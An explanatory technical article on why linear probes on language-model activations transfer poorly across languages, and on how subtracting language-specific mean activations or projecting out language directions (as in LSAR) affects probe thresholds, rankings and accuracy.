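# Subtracting language-specific mean activations to improve cross-lingual probe transfer

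## Linear probes and why they fail in another language

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers usually train probes on English, where labelled examples are plentiful. The same probe is often less accurate in another language, sometimes no better than chance. One simple remedy is to average the activations over a sample of text in each language, then subtract each language's average before applying the probe. This needs no labels in the new language. A related remedy removes the directions in activation space that distinguish languages. Both assume that much of the difference between, say, English and Hindi activations is unrelated to the concept, and whether they help depends on why the probe failed.

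### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors one after another. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each of its activations holds 3,584 numbers. Probing studies commonly use the activation at the last token of the input, the only position with access to the whole text.

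A linear probe computes a score from one activation x:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a single number. A score above the decision threshold, usually zero, counts as "concept present". Training picks the w and b that put as many labelled examples as possible on the correct side of the threshold, often by logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies, and the threshold sets a boundary perpendicular to w.

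*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probing to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied probing to truthfulness in language models. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the classes. A more flexible classifier might score higher, but as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out, it could do so with a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the model.

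Accuracy is the share of examples that score on the correct side of the threshold. The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every pair in reverse gives 0. Adding 10 to every score may lower accuracy sharply, but it doesn't change AUROC, which uses no threshold.

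### Transfer and the share of the gap recovered

A probe is trained on labelled examples in a source language and then tested on a target language. Zero-shot transfer accuracy is the probe's accuracy on a target language that had no labelled examples in its training data. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* that accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best.

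How bad such a drop is depends on what a probe could have achieved in the target language. In-language accuracy, the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on that language, serves as the ceiling. It gives a common scale for remedies:

share of the gap recovered = (corrected − plain transfer) / (in-language − plain transfer)

The same formula works with AUROC in place of accuracy. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem before it began to answer. For the model Qwen3-4B, the English probe averaged an AUROC of 0.729 over nine other languages, against 0.758 for in-language probes. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages raised the score to 0.741. That recovers (0.741 − 0.729) / (0.758 − 0.729), or about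 41% of the gap. (This remedy uses labels in the target languages, which subtracting averages does not.)

Because the gap is so small, the percentage is sensitive to the in-language probe's score. If a better in-language probe had reached 0.778, the same improvement would have closed only 24% of the gap. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also scales probe scores between a floor and a ceiling, though with a different floor, and warns that underestimating the ceiling inflates the result. This is a real risk in low-resource languages, where labelled data are scarce and in-language probes may be poorly trained.

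### Three causes of failure

An English probe can fail on Urdu because the Urdu activations are displaced from the English ones, which makes every score too high or too low and leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Alternatively, the concept may lie along a different direction in Urdu, so w is wrong. The model may also not encode the concept in Urdu at all, in which case no probe can detect it.

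*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy example in which a probe separates a model's correct answers from its hallucinations, meaning confident wrong answers. In English, hallucinations score around −5 and correct answers around 5, so a threshold at zero separates them almost perfectly. In Urdu, hallucinations score around 10 and correct answers around −10. The two groups are just as separable, but the English probe gets nearly everything backwards, and both accuracy and AUROC fall to about zero. If the Urdu hallucinations instead score around −15 and the correct answers around −5, the probe labels everything a hallucination. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is then 50%, although AUROC is still close to 1.

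The general rule comes from a standard formula that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, apply to probe transfer. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2), with SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes in the target language, Σ describes the spread within the classes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. Displacement does not affect AUROC because the formula includes neither b nor the language's overall position. If w is perpendicular to δ, the ratio is zero and AUROC is 0.5. If w points against δ, AUROC drops below 0.5. This happens even within one language. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes truth probes, trained on plain statements, whose AUROC on negated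 statements is close to zero in some early layers.

| Cause | Accuracy of the transferred probe | AUROC of the transferred probe | New probe trained in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Unchanged | Works |
| Different direction | Falls | Falls, below 0.5 if reversed | Works |
| Concept not encoded | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Fails |

Accuracy falls in all three failures, so it can't be used to distinguish them. AUROC stays the same when the activations are only displaced and falls in the other two cases. Only retraining the probe on the new language can show whether the concept has a different direction or is missing. Real failures can have more than one of these causes.

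The best evidence for **displacement** comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto's *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages (those with plenty of text on the web) and used it as a probe direction in 23 languages and three models. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, so a threshold set on the high-resource languages often misclassified them. One or two labelled examples per class in the target language were often enough to reset the threshold.

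The results of Paganelli and colleagues partly fit this picture. Their English probe lost little AUROC in other languages, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by 0.125 on average, four times the gap for in-language probes. Displacement may not be the only cause, though. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili, so a probability scale fitted to the English success rate would be wrong in Swahili even if the activations had not moved.

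A high AUROC can also overstate how well a probe detects a concept. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the conclusion of Aziz and colleagues on this ground. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, their English harmfulness probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.977 in all nine target languages. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in wording, the AUROC was still 0.993 in French, but it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 with the ordinary instructions and 0.53 with the similarly worded prompts, so the easier test contains clues unrelated to harm. Poor machine translation could explain the drop in Amharic, which had the worst translations, but not the drop in Telugu, which was about ten times larger than the one in Vietnamese even though the translations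 scored about equally well. On this evidence, resetting the probe's threshold cannot fully fix transfer to the hardest languages. However, Balani and Panda trained no probes in those languages, so we cannot tell from their results whether the concept has a different direction there or is missing.

A probe can also fail because the other language encodes the same information along a different direction. Datta and colleagues trained detectors in each language and tested them on questions about capital cities. Averaged over four models, these detectors had an AUROC of 0.70 in both Hindi and Urdu, while detectors trained on English scored 0.54 in Hindi and 0.52 in Urdu. The information is therefore present in both languages, but the English detectors miss it. However, the detectors were small neural networks. Unlike a linear probe, a network can rank examples differently when its inputs all shift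 by the same amount, so displacement may also account for part of this loss.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed the cosine between the English harmful-minus-harmless direction and its counterpart in four African languages. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. For Hausa, Twi and Amharic, the cosine was between about −0.15 and 0.14 in three models. For Swahili, it reached 0.46 in Llama but was slightly negative in the other two.

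That seems to conflict with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harm is readable in Amharic and Swahili along a shared direction. But the prompts differed, and a direction pooled from ten languages may transfer better than one from English alone. The cosine is also a poor guide to transfer, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and an ordinary cosine counts them equally. When Ying and colleagues compared probes across English datasets, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while a version weighted by how much the data vary explained at least 93%. A near-zero cosine suggests that the direction may differ, but retraining the probe is a better test.

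A probe can fail in another language because the model does not encode the concept there. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes in 17 languages to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. Four of the probes failed even in the language they were trained on. Their accuracy was 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic, where guessing gives 0.5. For these languages, the share of the gap recovered would be meaningless, because the ceiling (the accuracy of a probe trained on the language itself) is no higher than chance. However, each of these probes used only one layer and 180 training examples. The Basque probe did well with 163, which is evidence against a simple shortage of data, but a probe on another layer or with more examples might still detect the concept in Hindi.

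### Why the layer matters

The distance between two languages' activations varies by layer. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, fed LLaMA3-8B the same questions in five languages and plotted the activations at each layer. The languages form separate clusters in the early layers, move closer together in the middle layers, and separate again towards the end, where the model prepares to generate text in a particular language. Dutch and Italian stay near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean remain partly separate from it even in the middle layers.

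Probes follow the same pattern. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) trained probes for the difficulty of maths problems in 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, in-language probes did best around layer 30 and transferred probes around layer 16. Using the late layer for transfer lowered rank correlation (maximum 1) by 0.177, while using the middle layer for in-language probing lowered it by only 0.014. Choosing a middle layer therefore sacrifices little in-language performance, and a correction that greatly improves transfer at the last layer may only be making up for a poor choice of layer.

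Layer choice may explain some of the failures above. Datta and colleagues took their activations from the final layer. Balani and Panda picked layers by performance in English, so in Qwen2.5-7B they used layer 23 of 28 for the hard comparison and layer 13 for the easy one. Layer choice is unlikely to explain all of the collapse, though, because in their other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, they used layer 20 of 32 for the hard comparison and the drops were nearly as large.

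### What makes a language distant

A distant language is one whose structure differs greatly from the source language's. Linguists call this difference typological distance. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) computes it from 103 grammatical features in the URIEL database, such as word order and case marking. Other measures use vocabulary, sounds or shared ancestry, and no single measure is best for every task, according to *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026).

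A language's distance from English is a separate property from how much text there is to train on. Languages with little text are called low-resource, and researchers usually estimate the amount from a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Icelandic is low-resource but close to English, while Japanese is distant but has plenty of text. In most probing studies, though, the low-resource languages also tend to be the distant ones. Eight of the ten high-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues use belong to the Indo-European family, as English does, but only one of their six low-resource languages (Sinhala) does. A probe that fails on Khmer or Yoruba could therefore be failing because the language is distant from English or because it has little training text.

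Enevoldsen and colleagues chose their 15 languages to separate scarcity from distance, and found that scarcity had about three times the effect. But they measured how well models solve maths problems, and probe transfer may behave differently. Rahbar found a correlation of −0.66 between probe transfer accuracy and typological distance, but in-language accuracy also fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.74. Leaving out the four languages where the in-language probe failed weakens the transfer correlation to −0.47. Those four are also among the five most distant, so we can't tell from these data how much of the decline is due to transfer and how much to probes that never worked.

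## What subtracting a language mean does to a probe

For an ordinary linear probe trained on one language, subtracting each language's average activation only changes the threshold. It can therefore correct for a shift in another language's activations, but not for a concept direction that has changed or a concept that is missing.

### The additive hypothesis

The case for subtracting averages rests on the additive hypothesis, which treats an activation as a sum of three parts:

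activation = language mean + meaning + noise

The language part is one fixed vector per language. The meaning part depends on the content of the text, including whether the concept is present, and the noise is everything else. If the hypothesis holds, English and Hindi activations form two clouds of the same shape in different places, and shifting one onto the other makes a probe trained on English work in Hindi.

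That requires four things:

- The language part is the same for every text in the language, for a recipe as much as for a contract.
- A text and its translation have the same meaning part, so the concept lies along the same direction in both languages.
- The noise is unrelated to the concept and small enough not to drown it.
- The samples behind the averages have similar content. An average activation is the language part plus the average meaning of the sample, and those average meanings cancel between two languages only if they match.

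The idea goes back to Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* They studied multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model that Google trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. They reasoned that if mBERT's activations represent meaning independently of language, the difference between the activations for a sentence and its translation should depend only on the two languages, not on the sentence. To test this, they took 5,000 English–German sentence pairs, averaged each sentence's token activations into one vector, and averaged the differences between the German and English vectors. They then added this average difference to each English vector and found the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar results.

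This method needs translated sentences. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) instead averages the representations of ordinary Wikipedia sentences in each language and subtracts that average. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) states the hypothesis in its additive form and explains why an average should capture the language. Function words such as "the" and "of" occur in almost every sentence, so they contribute heavily to the average, while subject matter varies between sentences and mostly cancels out.

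Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, tested the idea by adding a language difference instead of removing one. They fed mBERT English sentences, added the difference between another language's average and the English average at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. The model then produced words in the other language, many of them correct translations. In a follow-up, *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020), they added larger multiples of the difference. More words switched language, but their Chinese and French samples became strings of function words and commas. That fits the explanation that function words dominate the average.

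Newer models also represent languages separately. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* is a 2026 study of Llama 3.2 1B that uses translated sentences from the European Parliament. In both a middle layer and the last layer, the activations for most sentences were closer to their own language's average than to any other language's. The sentences had the same content in every language, so content can't explain the separation.

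*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured how much of the difference between languages is a constant shift, using 101 basic words in 135 languages in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. When the model processed each word alone, the word's meaning accounted for 45% of the variation in activations, a constant shift per language for 26%, and effects specific to particular words in particular languages for 30%. With the words in an English sentence, the shares were 64%, 4% and 32%. Subtracting each language's mean removes the constant shift but not the effects specific to a word and language, which were larger in both set-ups. Some of those effects may be harmless noise, since there was only one activation per word and language. Testing single words in a translation model is also very different from using a truth probe in a chatbot.

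### Centering and mean shifting

Let μₛ be the average activation over a sample of source-language text and μₜ the average over a sample of target-language text, both at the layer the probe reads. There are two ways to use them.

**Per-language centering** subtracts each language's own mean from all its activations, before both training and testing:

x′ = x − μₛ for source text, x′ = x − μₜ for target text

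**Mean shifting** leaves the source activations alone and moves the target activations so that they have the source mean:

x′ = x + (μₛ − μₜ) for target text only

Liu and colleagues gave both formulas for mBERT, and Xiao and colleagues later applied mean shifting to probes on large language models. Mean shifting is more convenient when a probe already exists, because the probe needs no retraining.

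For a linear probe trained on one language, the two methods give identical scores. Subtracting μₛ from every training example moves the whole training set without changing its shape. Training therefore finds the same weights w and makes up for the move by changing the constant from b to b + w·μₛ. The score of a centered target example is then

w·(x − μₜ) + b + w·μₛ = w·x + b + w·(μₛ − μₜ)

which is also its score after mean shifting. (The match is only approximate if the training method penalises a large b, and it fails if the probe has no b at all.)

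### Why the correction only moves the threshold

The last term of that formula, w·(μₛ − μₜ), does not contain x, so the correction adds the same number to the score of every target example. Comparing the corrected scores with zero is the same as comparing the original scores with w·(μₜ − μₛ). Mean shifting therefore resets the threshold without labels.

Subtracting the target language's mean shifts all of the probe's scores in that language by the same amount, so AUROC within the language doesn't change. If an English probe ranks Swahili prompts badly, it will rank them just as badly after the subtraction. AUROC over a mixture of languages can change, because each language's scores shift by a different amount.

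The formula also shows that only displacement along w matters. If two languages form widely separated clusters but the displacement between them is perpendicular to w, the correction is zero. A plot of separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that centering will help a particular probe.

The correction does not require storing the means, because w·(μₛ − μₜ) is the probe's average score on the source sample minus its average on the target sample. It is enough to run the probe on unlabelled text in both languages and add the difference to each target score. The corrected target scores then have the same average as the source scores, which is right only if the concept is equally common in both samples.

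Thresholds do fail to carry over in practice. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* describes a 2026 test of classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from speech. The researchers chose a threshold on the training languages to reach a requested sensitivity, the share of patients the classifier catches. With unmodified activations, sensitivity stayed below 0.75 in every new language. Removing language information from the activations raised it to at least 0.75, without using recordings of patients who speak the new language.

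AUROC alone can't reveal this problem or its repair. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained hallucination probes on English and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Their AUROC was on average 0.043 below that of probes trained on Hinglish, and mean shifting could not recover any of that loss. A threshold chosen on English could also be badly wrong without affecting the reported figures. That risk is real here because one of the models, Mistral, answered 61% of the English questions faithfully but under 1% of the Hinglish ones.

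### A worked example

Suppose that, in the source language, the probe's scores average +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for examples without it. Scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is zero. The probe then classifies Φ(1), or about 84%, of each class correctly, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two class accuracies) is also about 84%.

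Suppose the target language is the same except that its activations are displaced by 1.5 along w. Because w has length 1, every score rises by 1.5, and the class averages become 2.5 and 0.5. The probe now correctly classifies 99% of the examples with the concept but only 31% of those without it, so balanced accuracy falls to 65%. Centering removes the displacement and brings balanced accuracy back to 84%.

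If the concept direction is also rotated by 60 degrees, the classes are only half as far apart along w, because cos 60° = 0.5. After centering, their averages along w are +0.5 and −0.5, and balanced accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%. A probe trained in the target language would still reach 84%, because the classes are as far apart as before along the rotated direction.

| Target language compared with source | Balanced accuracy before centering | After centering | AUROC, before and after |
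|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Displaced by 1.5 along w | 65% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Displaced by 1.5 perpendicular to w | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Concept direction rotated by 60° | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Displaced by 1.5 along w and rotated by 60° | 57% | 69% | 0.76 |

In the last row, centering recovers 45% of the gap between plain transfer and the in-language probe. The remaining 55% comes from the rotation, and no choice of threshold can recover it.

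Displacement does even more damage when the false-alarm rate must be low. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, a 2026 study of classifiers that detect when a speaker has finished, sets thresholds to allow 5% false alarms. In the example above, that threshold would be 0.645 in the source language. After a displacement of 1.5, the false-alarm rate would be 44%. Centering would bring it back to 5%, but only because the scores have the same spread in both languages. If their standard deviation in the target language were 2 instead of 1, the rate after centering would be 21%.

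### Where the result stops holding

When the training set contains more than one language, centering subtracts a different vector from each language's activations. This shifts the languages relative to each other, so training may produce different weights w. For example, if most of the English training prompts are harmful and most of the Hindi ones are harmless, an uncentered probe can score well by detecting English, and centering removes that shortcut. If w changes, the ranking of examples and the AUROC can change too.

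**Normalising the input.** Some probes rescale each activation before applying their weights. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average of the activation's own entries and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting a language mean beforehand changes the divisor by a different amount for each example, so the ranking of examples by score can change.

Subtracting a language mean can change how a probe ranks examples if the activations are then normalised, for instance by scaling each one to length 1. Take a probe that reads only the first coordinate, with w = (1, 0), and two examples, A = (1, 1) and B = (2, 4). After scaling, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.45. If the language mean is (0, 3), subtracting it first gives (1, −2) and (2, 1), which score 0.45 and 0.89 after scaling. B now ranks above A, even though the language mean is perpendicular to w and subtracting it would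 not change the scores of a linear probe applied to unscaled activations.

Paganelli and colleagues instead standardise with fixed statistics. They subtract an average from each coordinate and divide by a spread, both computed from the training data. Because every example gets the same treatment, the probe is still linear and mean shifting still only moves its threshold.

Many studies of multilingual models match sentences with their translations by cosine similarity instead of using a classifier. Cosine depends on where the origin is, so centering can reorder the matches. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting (10, 0) from both, their cosine is −1. Centering can also give different results from mean shifting, even though straight-line distances are the same under both.

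Liu and colleagues give a reason to prefer mean shifting over centering in this setting. Centering leaves short vectors, and the same error in the estimated mean rotates a short vector more than a long one. On one sentence-matching test, mBERT scored 63.2 for German without correction, 65.8 with mean shifting and 59.6 with centering. Russian, French and Chinese followed the same pattern. However, Libovický and colleagues found that centering improved cosine matching.

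Part of a gain measured by cosine may also have nothing to do with language. Mathewson measured the ratio of the distance between different concepts to the distance between the same concept in different languages. For single words, the ratio was 1.15 before any correction and 2.46 after per-language centering. Subtracting one common average from all languages raised it to 1.76, nearly half of that improvement, although this only moves the origin and leaves the differences between languages intact.

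All three exceptions apply to the probes in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026). Each probe is a linear map from the activations a speech encoder produces for a spoken sentence to a vector for the sentence's English text. The probes apply layer normalisation first, some are trained on dozens of languages at once, and they are tested on finding the right sentence by cosine similarity. Centering helped some encoders a lot and others hardly at all, and the threshold argument can't explain either result.

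The argument also fails for neural network probes and for corrections made partway through a model. When Liu and colleagues used mBERT to label parts of speech, they corrected the activations at one layer and passed them through the later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so the correction could do more than move a threshold.

### Estimating the mean

Published sample sizes vary widely. Xiao and colleagues used about 480 translated pairs, Pires and colleagues 5,000 sentence pairs, Libovický and colleagues about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per language, and Liu and colleagues about 5 million tokens per language.

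Correcting a linear probe takes little target-language text, because only the error in the estimated mean along w affects the probe's scores. In the worked example, the scores of a balanced, unlabelled sample have a standard deviation of √2, so the average of n scores has a standard error of √(2/n). If the source mean is known precisely, the expected balanced accuracy after correction is about 82% with 10 target texts and 83.9% with 100, compared with 84.1% for a perfect estimate. Using more than 100 texts can therefore add only about 0.2 percentage points.

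Cosine comparison needs more texts to estimate the mean, because errors in every direction affect the result. Suppose an activation has 3,584 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 100 texts is then off by about 0.1 along any one direction, but the whole error vector has a length of about 6.

The sample's content matters more than its size. *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, a 2025 paper on making models answer in a chosen language, points out that a raw language mean reflects both the language and the content of the text used to compute it. With translated text, the content is the same in every language and cancels out of μₛ − μₜ. If the English sample is news and the Hindi sample is film reviews, that difference stays in the correction and moves the threshold. Translated text is therefore safer in principle, although Xiao and colleagues found that about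 7,000 untranslated questions per language worked nearly as well, or slightly better, depending on the layer.

A probe's best threshold can change with writing style, even within English. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a 2026 study of medical questions, tested probes that predict whether an answer is correct. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.74 on textbook wording and between 0.54 and 0.68 on other styles, such as clinical notes and colloquial speech. For one model, AUROC was slightly higher on patients' wording than on textbook wording, but a threshold tuned on one style still didn't carry over to another. An average over Wikipedia sentences may therefore be a poor correction for a probe used on chat messages. The safest sample for computing the mean has the same style and prompt template as the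 probe's real inputs.

The sample must also come from the token positions the probe uses. A probe on the last token needs the average of last-token activations, because an average over all tokens mostly describes other positions. If the probe uses the average activation of a whole text, the language mean should be the average of those text averages. Liu and colleagues and *ReCoVeR the Target Language* instead pool all tokens, which gives long texts more weight.

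The choice of token position also affects how much there is to correct. Xiao and colleagues compared probes that read the last token with probes that average the tokens, using questions with true and false premises. Within a language, the last-token probes were 86.8% accurate and the averaging probes 86.1%. In other languages, accuracy fell to 84.0% for the last-token probes and 79.5% for the averaging probes.

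### Using the correction on incoming text

To apply the right correction, a system must know what language each text is in. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a small language detector, but detectors make mistakes. In a test by Libovický and colleagues that covered 73 languages, FastText, a widely used detector, identified the right language for 91.4% of Wikipedia sentences. A mistake shifts the score by the difference between the probe's average scores in the two languages. That shift may often be small, because related languages are the easiest to confuse, and Libovický and colleagues found that the means of related languages tend to be close together in mBERT.

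Text that mixes languages has no obvious mean to subtract. If a probe averages over tokens, a reasonable choice under the additive hypothesis is to subtract the average of the two languages' means, weighted by each language's share of the tokens. There is no equivalent rule for a last-token probe, but one could assign the text to its main language or treat a common mixture such as Hinglish as a language with its own mean.

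With enough Hinglish text, computing a separate Hinglish mean requires the fewest assumptions. Singh's results are only weak evidence for treating Hinglish as Hindi. Probes trained on Hindi beat those trained on English in all six comparisons, but Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in Hindi questions with English ones, and the Hindi probes had been trained on the originals. AUROC also doesn't measure where the Hinglish mean lies.

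For a language with no stored mean, the system can use the mean of a close relative, leave the scores uncorrected, or collect unlabelled text until it can estimate a mean. In the worked example, 100 texts were plenty. However, the first 100 messages a system receives may contain the concept much less often than the training data did, which would make the new threshold wrong.

### Resetting the threshold with labelled examples

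A few labelled examples in the target language can have the same effect as subtracting the mean, if the threshold is set halfway between the average scores of the two classes. In the worked example, one labelled example per class gives an expected balanced accuracy of 79%, two give 81% and five give 83%. Estimating the mean from ten unlabelled texts gives about 82%. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that one or two examples per class were often enough to repair a harmfulness probe in low-resource languages.

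In this idealised case, one labelled example is only as informative as two unlabelled ones, so unlabelled text is the better choice wherever labels are hard to get. But the halfway point, which requires labels, doesn't depend on how common the concept is in the sample. Labelled examples also make it possible to check whether the probe works, although that takes more than one or two. Mean shifting alone doesn't reveal a failure, because the average corrected score matches the source-language average even when the probe's direction is useless in the target language.

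Labels help less when the same correction is applied to every language. Paganelli and colleagues adjusted their English probe's probabilities using labelled problems from all ten languages together. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates fell only from 0.125 to 0.099, whereas a probe trained on all ten languages reached 0.043. A single adjustment can't fix this because the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Mean shifting adjusts each language separately, but it would raise the average prediction in Swahili to the English success rate, far above the true Swahili rate.

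## Projecting out the directions that identify a language

Projection removal deletes each activation's component in the language subspace, a small set of directions along which languages differ. It needs no language label at test time, whereas per-language centering needs one for every text and can only move the threshold of an ordinary linear probe. Texts in the same language also differ along these directions, and projection removal deletes those differences too.

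### One map for every text

Put r perpendicular directions, each of length 1, side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Projection removal turns an activation x into

x′ = x − UUᵀx

Uᵀx gives the component of x along each of the r directions, and multiplying by U turns these components back into a vector. The formula is the same for every language.

To compare this with centering, write an activation as its language mean plus a remainder, x = μ + d. Suppose U covers every direction along which the language means differ. Projection then sends all the means to a single point, a. Centering gives

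x′ = d

and projection removal gives

x′ = a + d − UUᵀd

Projection removal therefore equalises the means, as centering does. Unlike centering, it keeps the vector a, which is the same for every text, and it deletes the part of d that lies in the language subspace.

Projection helps with text that mixes languages. Under the additive hypothesis, the mean of Hinglish lies on the line between the Hindi and English means, and projection sends every point on that line to the point a, so nobody has to decide how much of a prompt is Hindi. Projection may only partly correct a language that was not used to choose U, because that language's mean can differ from the others along directions outside the subspace.

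Projection can also change how a probe ranks examples. Take a frozen probe, meaning one fitted before the edit. Its score on a projected activation is

w·x′ + b = (w − UUᵀw)·x + b

so editing the activations has the same effect as deleting the language directions from the probe's weights. If those parts of w mostly picked up noise, AUROC rises. If they carried the concept, it falls. A retrained probe, fitted again on projected activations, can choose new weights, but only from the directions that remain.

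### Directions from the language means

The simplest way to find the subspace is to compare the language means. Two means differ along one direction, three differ along at most two, and L means differ along at most L − 1. To see why, pick one language and list the differences between its mean and each of the other L − 1 means. Any other difference comes from subtracting two vectors on that list:

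μ₃ − μ₂ = (μ₃ − μ₁) − (μ₂ − μ₁)

Eleven languages therefore give at most ten directions, out of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, use this idea in a method called LSAR:

1. Average the activations of a text sample in each language, and make the L means the columns of a matrix M.
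2. Subtract the average of the columns, μ̄, from every column.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors the result into USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the matching entries of S measure how far the language means spread along each.
4. Keep the r directions with the largest spread.
5. Delete those directions from every activation with the formula above.

The published algorithm then replaces μ̄ with a shared vector perpendicular to the subspace and runs the decomposition again. This doesn't change which directions the method deletes. The new vector is μ̄ minus its component in the subspace, so the differences from it still lie in the same subspace. When r = L − 1, the new vector is the point a where all the projected means land.

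LSAR needs samples in known languages but no translations. Xie and colleagues used 10,000 web sentences per language and normally set r to L − 1. They first tested it on Tatoeba, a collection of sentences with English translations, using cosine similarity to find each sentence's translation. The table gives the share of correct matches, averaged over 36 languages, for three encoder models.

| Model | No correction | Centering | LSAR |
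|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 37.5% | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| XLM | 28.1% | 27.1% | 33.2% |
| XLM-R | 57.7% | 61.1% | 65.1% |

LSAR's advantage over centering must come from keeping the shared vector a, from removing variation within languages, or from both. Keeping this vector may matter by itself, since cosine similarity depends on the origin. Xie and colleagues did not test the two separately. No correction noticeably changed the 95.5% score of LaBSE, an encoder trained on translated sentences.

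Centering nearly matched LSAR on a task where questions and candidate answers came in eleven languages. With a version of mBERT trained on questions in all eleven, mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100) was 23.4 without correction, 44.7 with centering and 45.9 with LSAR. Equalising the means therefore accounts for most of LSAR's improvement. Deleting only one, two or three directions gave 26.3, 28.7 and 31.5, because the languages' means still differed along the remaining directions.

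In their test closest to probing, Xie and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell positive from negative product reviews in English, then tested it on reviews in English, German, French and Japanese. At layer 11 of XLM-R's 24, LSAR raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.3%. At the last layer, it raised the average from 79.8% to 88.5%, and accuracy in Japanese from 67.1% to 86.0%. English accuracy barely changed. With LSAR, average accuracy was higher at the last layer than at layer 11, so in this test LSAR did more than make up for a poor choice of layer.

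Deleting too few directions could lower accuracy. At the last layer, French accuracy was 83.6% without correction, 76.6% after deleting two directions and 88.0% after deleting all three. This is likely because displacements along different directions had partly cancelled in the French scores, and deleting only some of them disrupted that cancellation.

If so, centering might have achieved much of the same gain. Xie and colleagues left it out of this test because, they said, their embeddings were already normalised. Centering would be redundant if normalising included subtracting each language's mean, but not if it only scaled each embedding to length 1.

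The deleted directions reflect syntactic similarity between languages as well as language identity. Xie and colleagues measured how similar each language is to English in the deleted part of the activations, and correlated this with its syntactic similarity to English. The correlation was 0.69 for mBERT and 0.75 for XLM-R, compared with −0.27 and 0.13 in the part that remained. Deleting these directions may therefore harm a probe for a grammatical property more than one for sentiment.

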